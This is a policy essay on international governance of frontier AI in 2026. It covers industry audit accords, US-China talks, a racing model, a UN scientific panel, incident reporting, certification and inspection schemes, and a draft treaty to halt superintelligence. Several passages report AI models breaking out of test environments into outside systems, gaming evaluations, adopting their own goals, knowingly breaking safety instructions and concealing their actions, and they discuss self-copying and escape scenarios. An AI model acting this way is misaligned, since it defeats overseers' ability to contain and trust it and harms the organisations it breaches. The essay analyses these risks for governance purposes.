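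The United States can regulate the training and internal testing of AI that European law may not cover. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The companies have since set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They are also to announce by then a process for ensuring that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to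 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also gives January dates for board reviews.

The accord's audits address the summer's break-ins more directly than most of the utility tools do, because an auditor could check how a developer isolates its test machines. But each company hires its own auditor, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Even then, Hugging Face's French office or a hospital in Kenya would depend on American officials to enforce it. All six signatories are American, so the accord does nothing about a careless laboratory in another country.

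The developers disagree about how much power a binding law should give the government. OpenAI's plan would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If they missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The plan would also require periodic outside assessments of powerful models that a developer uses internally, and it calls for audit standards that work across countries. Anthropic went further in its June statement, accepting that the government should be able to block an unsafe release if it followed a transparent process set out in law.

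In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed extending this power to training. His proposed law for frontier developers would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government stop a risky training run. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

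David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The history of American airline licensing is a reason to take the charge seriously, and Anthropic is one of the companies that such a law might protect from competition. Rules that apply only to frontier developers would at first cover Anthropic and its largest rivals, but they would also cover a start-up as soon as it became a serious competitor. Sacks's objection is stronger against giving officials wide discretion over who may train a model than against putting evaluators in every frontier laboratory.

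Amodei's plan would do more for foreigners than either the AI Act or the accord, since it would bind developers during training, wherever their customers lived. But it would bind only developers within American jurisdiction. Rivals catch up so quickly that an American developer could lose much of its lead over a Chinese one by waiting two or three months. China could impose a matching wait on its own developers, but each government would need some way of knowing that the other country's developers were complying.

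## Does frontier AI meet the conditions for shared governance?

If the United States and China each slowed its own developers and checked on the other, they would be managing a shared danger, much as the four sealing powers did in 1911. The research on commons and treaties suggested six conditions that help such cooperation last, and in late 2026 frontier AI does not fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Verdict | Main obstacle |
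|---|---|---|
| The actors that matter are few, and all take part | Partly met | Others can soon do what only the leaders could do before |
| Members can observe one another's conduct | Mostly unmet | Developers train and test models in private |
| Members can penalise outsiders or pay them to join | Partly met | Safer conduct would not earn China more chips |
| Those who create the danger also stand to lose from it | Partly met by the host states | Each also wants to lead, and most other countries share only the danger |
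| The world can survive its first mistakes and learn from them | Partly met | Nobody could undo some of the possible failures |
| National authorities can enforce rules at home | Partly met | Binding rules mostly miss internal testing |

### Few leaders, many followers

About a dozen companies build models at or near the frontier. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Amazon, and the Chinese ones include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain also has some authority over its work. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that private American investment in AI was $110 billion and that Chinese investment was expected to reach $98 billion in 2025. Together the two countries spend more on AI than the rest of the world.

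Even fewer companies supply the advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. An agreement among five or six governments could therefore cover nearly all frontier training.

But other developers catch up quickly. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for hacking, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Developers of closed models also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is longer than either figure.

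The cost of using AI models is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The estimate excludes training costs, but an attacker who can download a model doesn't need to train one.

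An agreement among the leaders could therefore govern how they test a dangerous new ability and who gets it first. On Epoch AI's figure, that might give defenders about half a year to repair the software that a new hacking model could attack. The agreement could not keep the ability scarce for long unless developers also stopped publishing models that have it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face's investigators did benefit from an open-weight model, and a Chinese developer that stopped publishing would also lose influence and customers abroad.

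### What the others can see

Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show which model is running inside or how well its developer has isolated it. In 2026 even developers sometimes did not know. Anthropic learned of its incidents only by searching old records. The public heard about Google's incidents about four months after they happened.

Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders a model's parameters or training process. Chatham House also sees no reason for the American government to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home. So far the two governments have agreed only to alert each other to serious incidents, which relies on each government to report its own.

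### Chips as a penalty

The United States and its allies could deny chips and rented computing power to any developer that refused to follow safety rules. That would be a heavier penalty than most treaties have had. The rule of November 2026 extended American control to many foreign data centres.

But a penalty persuades a country to join an agreement only if joining ends the penalty. In the ten-country example, an outsider facing a penalty of 8 gained 4, and would have gained 5 by joining. If the penalty continued after it joined, it would lose 3, so it would stay out. American chip controls resemble this second case. They exist to protect American security and technological leadership, so a Chinese laboratory with excellent precautions would get no more chips than a careless one.

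The same officials are handling both the penalty and the talks. The export-control agency BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the AI talks with China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day. The United States could have offered to relax the rule in exchange for safety commitments, but neither government has announced such a trade.

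Each use of the penalty also gives China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said after the summit that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building their own supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in saying the controls work, but Yang Jianlei, writing in a Chinese Communist Party journal, conceded that China still relied on others for high-end training chips (*What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger*, 红旗文稿, 2026). Yang added that outside pressure often spurs innovation. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet made working chips.

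China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, then suspended them the next month as part of a truce with the United States. The chip penalty is therefore real, but using it could provoke damaging retaliation, and it will probably weaken over the coming years.

### Two governments with the same fear

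The clearest Chinese warning about loss of control came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that these models might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Qing concluded that no country could handle such risks alone.

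American officials have used milder language. Six days earlier, Bessent had said the two countries expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents had agreed at the White House in September to hold regular talks on AI and open the channel for incidents.

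*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of that agreement. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House had said both sides would use the American term. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would require an alert. An American official who learned of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not know whether to alert Beijing.

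In Shenzhen the presidents went further and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a similar commitment about the use of nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, the new agreement bars AI from starting a major military operation on its own. It would not stop either country from building AI weapons or using AI to plan attacks.

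Both governments also want to lead in AI. At the September summit, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. Qing Yuan objected to American export controls and to small groups of countries making rules without the rest, and proposed starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might build trust, but neither government would learn from them how the other's laboratories contain their models.

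The rivalry even affects how people interpret accidents. In July, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) argued in *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, that the United States paid too little attention to safety, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof.

Blomquist and colleagues describe the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would prefer that both invest in safety, but fears that its rival will spend the money on weapons or economic advantage instead. The researchers also suggest that a great power might gain enough from safety to provide some of it alone, as the United States could have done by cutting CFCs. It would do so only if it valued the safety more than the lead it might lose.

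### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a fear could affect developers. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

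A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when

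*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because winning depends more on ability and less on cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the leader can take precautions only up to a limit. Beyond it, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader therefore chooses

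*s* = *Δ* / *e*

where *Δ* is its lead in ability over the second team, again with a maximum of 1. A narrow lead means few precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
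| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge usually raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has less room to be careful. But when ability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own. Extra teams can also slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

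This does not necessarily count against the openness that an agreement needs. The model concerns knowledge of ability, which developers already advertise through benchmark scores, while inspectors would mainly look at precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help teams escape the dangerous equilibrium, and that shared projects and trust could reduce enmity.

The model also assumes one race with one winner. Real rivals have followed the leaders within months, so coming first is worth less than in the model, unless AI starts to improve itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up. The model is therefore useful for showing the direction of each effect, not for forecasting percentages. The effect of enmity is especially useful to know, because governments can change enmity more easily than they can change the technology.

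### Countries that share only the danger

Most countries are far from leading in AI. Qing Yuan's essay cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture investment. Qing Yuan uses these figures to argue on behalf of poorer countries, though China itself is one of the two leading powers.

Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes international talks on AI safety, told Zhang (张勇, 2026), in *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?*, that some African countries are still building electricity networks and lack the money to compete in AI, but feel pressure to try. He said many also fear a new kind of technological dependence. Miailhe wants the leading countries to slow down so that others have time to work out how to share the benefits.

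These countries have little to bargain with. Chatham House finds that many would rather secure access to AI than press for strict rules. That is understandable, since a government that annoyed the United States or China might lose its supply of chips or models and would still face the same danger. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have more influence because they supply things that every frontier developer needs, and they could make their cooperation depend on safety rules.

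Host states could agree on precautions without the rest of the world, just as a few sealing powers protected the seal herd for everyone. But the host states would then decide how much risk is acceptable based only on their own interests. Guaranteed access to models could persuade other countries to support an agreement, though it would not compensate them for a catastrophe.

### Which mistakes could the world survive?

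The failures of 2026 were useful warnings. Zhong Yan compared OpenAI's models to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The developers could stop the models, the damage was limited, and within months six companies had promised audits. Qing Yuan describes a more damaging failure, in which a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. Conflicting national rules on reporting flaws delayed the response. The essay does not name the model. People can usually repair such a flaw once they know about it.

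Other failures would continue after everyone had recognised the mistake. A developer cannot recall a dangerous model once its parameters have been published or stolen. A model that copied itself to computers its developer could not find would be equally hard to recall, and if it was also good at hiding, there might be no earlier incident to learn from. If someone used AI to design a contagious disease, switching off the model would not stop the outbreak.

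Experts disagree about how likely the worst failures are. Miailhe cites an estimate of 20%, which he attributes to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, and says industries such as aviation accept only risks far below 1%. Zhong Yan quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. This dispute makes an international agreement harder to reach, because a government that shares LeCun's view will see little reason to pay for precautions.

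Chatham House expects lasting cooperation on AI to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than acting together. Nuclear operators followed this pattern after the Three Mile Island accident, as did electricity regulators after the 2003 blackout. But waiting for a crisis works only if the first one is bad enough to make governments act and still leaves them able to recover.

### Enforcement at home

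Both host states could enforce rules on their own developers. The American government showed in June that it could shut down a model within days, although its arrangements for auditing internal tests are still voluntary. Since 2023 China has required many providers of public AI services to conduct security assessments and register their algorithms, but those rules exclude research that a company does not offer to the public. Miailhe says China's latest AI safety framework, published in September, covers loss of control, though earlier versions were guidance rather than law.

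### The case for national advantage

The main alternative to joint management is for the United States to keep as large a lead as it can and handle the risks itself. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The racing model supports a stronger version of his argument. If a leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, a comfortable lead allows it to be careful, and a treaty that narrowed the lead could make it less careful.

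Joint rules could also do harm directly. Defenders need capable models to find software flaws before attackers do, and criminals would ignore a limit on such models that law-abiding defenders obeyed. The limit would also delay useful research, such as work on new medicines. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. And if two evenly matched countries agreed to stop development for a year and one secretly continued, the other could end up far behind.

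In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson attacked the call to slow down as an irrational response and saw the sudden agreement among rival developers as a bad sign. Krasodomski, in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), took Anthropic's warnings more seriously but cautioned against using them as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

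The break-ins of 2026 weaken the argument that a lead brings safety. American models carried them out, mostly during American companies' own tests, and a larger lead over China would not have protected Hugging Face. A lead also keeps a capability from others only briefly, as the open-weight models show. The measures that widen a lead can also increase enmity. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but enmity also doubled, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's level of safety would remain 0.6. Nobody has measured how much the chip controls have changed the lead or the enmity.

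The danger of cheating depends on what the countries promise. Suppose they agree to isolate the machines on which they test hacking models. A country that cheats saves a little money and risks letting a model loose on its own networks, while the honest country loses almost nothing by keeping its word, so the agreement could make sense even with imperfect inspections. Developers could also still build the models and give them to security teams for defense. But if the countries agree not to build models above a certain level of ability, a country that cheats could gain a decisive advantage.

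The objection about entrenchment can be only partly answered. An agreement could exempt developers far from the frontier, and governments could pay for shared test facilities. But as with Amodei's plan, the full rules would still apply to a start-up once it became a serious rival.

Precautions may also not be enough, because a future model could be too dangerous to build with any safeguards developers know how to make. Only a limit on models' abilities would then help. The American government would have good reason to reject such a limit while it could not check that China was obeying it. But building the model first would not make it any safer for the country that did.

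## What could an international AI agency do?

An international agency could in principle do the checking that the American and Chinese governments cannot do for themselves. Most proposals would also give it other work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies: a commission of scientists, an organisation that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models, which also include forums for political agreement and bodies that respond to emergencies.

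Both papers rely heavily on comparisons with existing institutions. Maas and Villalobos warn that such comparisons can mislead, because many of those institutions are decades old and governments now tend to extend an existing body or sign a non-binding agreement instead of creating a new institution. Government action on AI since then has mostly followed this pattern.

| Task | Precedent | What existed in early December 2026 |
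|---|---|---|
| **Agree on the facts** | The UN's climate panel | A UN panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting of governments |
| **Warn other countries of accidents** | The nuclear accident convention of 1986 | An American-Chinese channel of unclear scope |
| **Set standards and certify countries** | Audits of aviation regulators | Voluntary declarations |
| **Inspect, and enforce limits** | Nuclear safeguards and arms control | Research and draft treaties |
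| **Share access** | A reserve of nuclear fuel | A Chinese-led organisation with 29 signatories |

### Agreeing on the facts

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists assess published research but do no new research for it, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow (the last full cycle took about eight years), but governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have already approved. The first report, in 1990, gave governments a common starting point for the climate convention they signed in 1992.

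In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, the week before the first Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. It found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's view that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Governments can discuss this at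 the Dialogue, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

On 21 September, ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a short brief on that one incident, something the IPCC is not built to do. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

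Critics doubted early on that the IPCC model would suit AI. Maas and Villalobos cite the argument that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that scientists agree much less about some of AI's risks. The September brief partly answers this, because experts can establish what happened in a particular week in July even if they disagree about the next ten years.

They need the records, but the panel has no power to demand them from a company. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas researchers on digital technology often depend on companies for data. The Hugging Face case was unusually well documented because the victim published a timeline. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, suggested at the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should have to share the full record of an agent's actions.

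Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and that this is a political choice that could obscure who is accountable. Salvaggio acknowledges that the July report elsewhere traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The September brief also criticises training methods, which developers choose. The definition may still do damage if governments copy it into law.

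### Warning other countries

At the same Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an international system for reporting AI incidents, and Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of an AI incident (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

The nuclear industry's system grew out of the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. They later added a scale from 0 to 7 so that officials everywhere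 would rate the severity of accidents in roughly the same way.

AI has no such scale, although the alerts that the United States and China have promised each other would need one. A scale would be easy to agree on, and it would not require anyone to reveal how a model works.

A government could stay silent about an AI incident, and nothing would alert other countries the way a radiation alarm in Sweden did after Chernobyl. An agency could reduce this problem by accepting reports from companies, victims and outside testers as well as from governments. If the testing firm Irregular had been obliged to tell an agency as well as its clients, the incidents at Google might have become known well before September. The reports would have to stay confidential at first, because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw.

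### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would assess governments rather than developers. It would set minimum standards for how a country regulates AI and certify the countries that met them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs for AI.

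Civil aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national regulators. Early in 2015 its auditors found serious faults in how Thailand's regulator vetted airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States did too. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. ICAO imposed no penalties itself, but countries that Thai airlines wanted to fly to acted on its judgement.

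Suppose a developer moves its riskiest hacking tests to Malaysia. The AI organisation's assessors would check whether Malaysia had a law on such tests, and a regulator with enough qualified staff and a record of using its powers. If they found that nobody inspected the test networks, Malaysia might get a year to fix this before losing its certificate. If its data centres earn $5 billion a year from foreign customers, 80% of it from member countries, and a competent inspectorate would cost $50 million, Malaysia would be risking $4 billion a year to save $50 million. It would almost certainly hire the inspectors.

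If the assessors refused the United States a certificate, members would have to stop buying from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which would immediately hurt their own businesses. Few governments would do it, and the American government would know that. The Montreal Protocol's members lost little by shutting out foreign CFCs, but for most countries the only close substitute for American AI is Chinese AI.

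Another weakness of the import rule is that customs officers cannot always tell how a product was made. The ozone negotiators ran into this problem. Officers could recognise a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator, but not a circuit board that had been cleaned with CFCs, because it no longer contained any. Under the protocol, members had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and in 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible. Similarly, a car that an engineer designed with an uncertified AI model looks the same as any other car, and a downloaded model does not pass through customs at all. The export half of the plan is far more practical, because advanced chips, like CFCs, come from a small number of factories.

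The plan improves on most treaties by basing certification on what a government does, so a country could not gain protection merely by signing. The ozone treaty did this to a small extent, since a non-member could escape the trade limits by showing that it was complying. But good laws that nobody applies can mislead assessors. The Financial Action Task Force, another model for Trager and colleagues, rates countries' controls on money laundering. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules on paper but that most were much worse at applying them.

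Ho and colleagues worry that AI moves too fast for an international body to keep its standards current, and the case for that concern has become stronger. If the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, it grows between 11-fold and 64-fold in the two years that governments might need to negotiate a text. Certification suits this pace better than technical rules would, because the assessors examine the regulator and leave it to update the details.

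Certification looks promising for keeping careless tests out of countries with weak regulators. But a certification scheme cannot force the United States or China to comply, so at least one of them would need to join and enforce the scheme by restricting access to its market, as the United States does in aviation.

### How nuclear inspectors count

Certification checks whether a government supervises its developers. Where governments do not trust one another at all, they usually want to count something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts uranium and plutonium. A country declares what it has, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. For each site they calculate

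*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 511 kg, then 9 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so it would want an explanation.

Measurements are never exact. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals that show tampering, and surprise visits.

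Inspectors who check only what a country declares can miss a hidden programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a complex that the IAEA regularly visited. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of enrichment. Countries have to accept it separately, and some have not. Inspectors also need a country's continued permission. Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and the IAEA could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium.

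The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is which countries an agency would need to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept inspections. The IAEA mainly works to keep other countries from acquiring them, and it reports violations to the UN Security Council, where those five countries have vetoes. An AI agency designed this way would have power over almost every country except the United States and China, whose developers create most of the danger.

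Cold War arms control is a closer precedent for inspecting the leaders in AI. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah for 13 years, and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, to check what left the gates. The treaty worked even though the two governments deeply distrusted each other, until a dispute over Russian violations ended it in 2019.

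### What inspectors could count for AI

Chips are the best candidate. They are physical, expensive and hard to make. Large data centres are even easier to find, because they use as much electricity as a city and show up on satellite images. The amount of computing in a training run follows from the number of chips:

*computing used = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × time*

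A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An agency that knew where those chips were could estimate the largest model anyone could have trained on them.

| What inspectors would check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sales records, serial numbers, location signals | Smuggled chips, or new factories nobody declared |
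| **Data centres** | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| **Training runs** | Records of the chips' activity, with spot checks | Progress from better methods instead of more computing |
| **Isolation of test machines** | Visits, and attempts to connect from inside | Mistakes that staff make after the visit |

Nobody keeps such a count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to be useful for a treaty.

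A trusted server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets a signed answer within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for estimating a chip's location. Location checks are harder to build if they must also work when a chip's owner tries to cheat.

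Checking what the chips did is harder again. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had developers save copies of a model during training together with a record of the data. An inspector can rerun short stretches and see whether each copy leads to the next. Their methods caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but on small language models. The method depends on sampling. If a fraction *f* of the record is false and the inspector reruns *n* stretches at random,

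*chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

With 60 spot checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of exposing a record in which 5% of entries are false, but only a 45% chance if 1% are false. Spot checks of declared chips also cannot detect chips the developer never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protected whistleblowers. Several of these still need serious engineering. The most important test is whether they work between rival governments, which have not yet tried them on each other.

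China objects to showing inspectors a model's parameters. Nuclear inspections raise a similar concern, and the 1997 agreement lets a plant cover sensitive equipment while inspectors are there. For AI, keeping machines off the internet is the precaution that would have mattered most in 2026, and it may also be the least intrusive to check, because an inspector can test whether a machine can reach the internet without learning anything about the model on it. Most work on verification has gone into measuring training runs, which seems odd when this easier job is still undone. However, an inspector who visits once a year would miss a cable that someone plugs in the following week.

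### A treaty to stop

The most drastic plan for using such inspections comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects that if developers use current methods to build AI far more capable than humans, it will kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

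The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft would also ban some research, because better methods could let a developer do more with less computing power. People could keep using existing models.

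These limits are very strict. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the ceiling. The limits are strict so that a single small violation would achieve little. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of capacity would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

A fixed ceiling would still become less restrictive over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods accounted for all of that, then two years into the treaty 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 10²⁵ at the start. That is why the draft restricts research. This restriction is also the hardest part to verify, because inspectors can count chips but a new idea may leave little physical evidence.

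Its enforcement provisions will put off many governments. If a country went ahead regardless, members could move from trade restrictions to sabotage and finally to military action against its chips. Nobody should want a treaty that might start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues would answer that the alternative is worse, which is true if they are right about the danger. But a government that thinks the risk of extinction is small will see certain and enormous harm, including lost medicines and slower growth, and a remedy that could itself be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will.

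The draft is still useful to people who reject its ceiling. It describes what any serious limit would require, and a coalition could adopt its chip register and monitoring with a much higher ceiling, or before setting one.

### Access, and China's organisation

A country that gives up something under such a treaty will want something in return. Ho and colleagues propose a partnership to spread access to frontier AI, and mention as one precedent the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which has stored low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country that accepts inspections can buy from the bank if its supply fails for reasons beyond its control, so it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. An AI agency could provide a similar backup for customers like those who lost access to Fable 5 in June by keeping a capable model running in several countries for members that met its safety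 standards.

Sharing access to an AI model could also spread its dangers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The agency could limit this risk by running the model itself and never handing over the parameters, so that it could refuse suspicious requests. It would still need a developer willing to supply the model and a host state willing to allow it, and the American government has shown little interest in giving up control over such models.

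China has promoted its own international AI organisation partly as a way to widen access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organisation will be based in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which makes it more formal than anything Western governments have signed on frontier safety since 2023.

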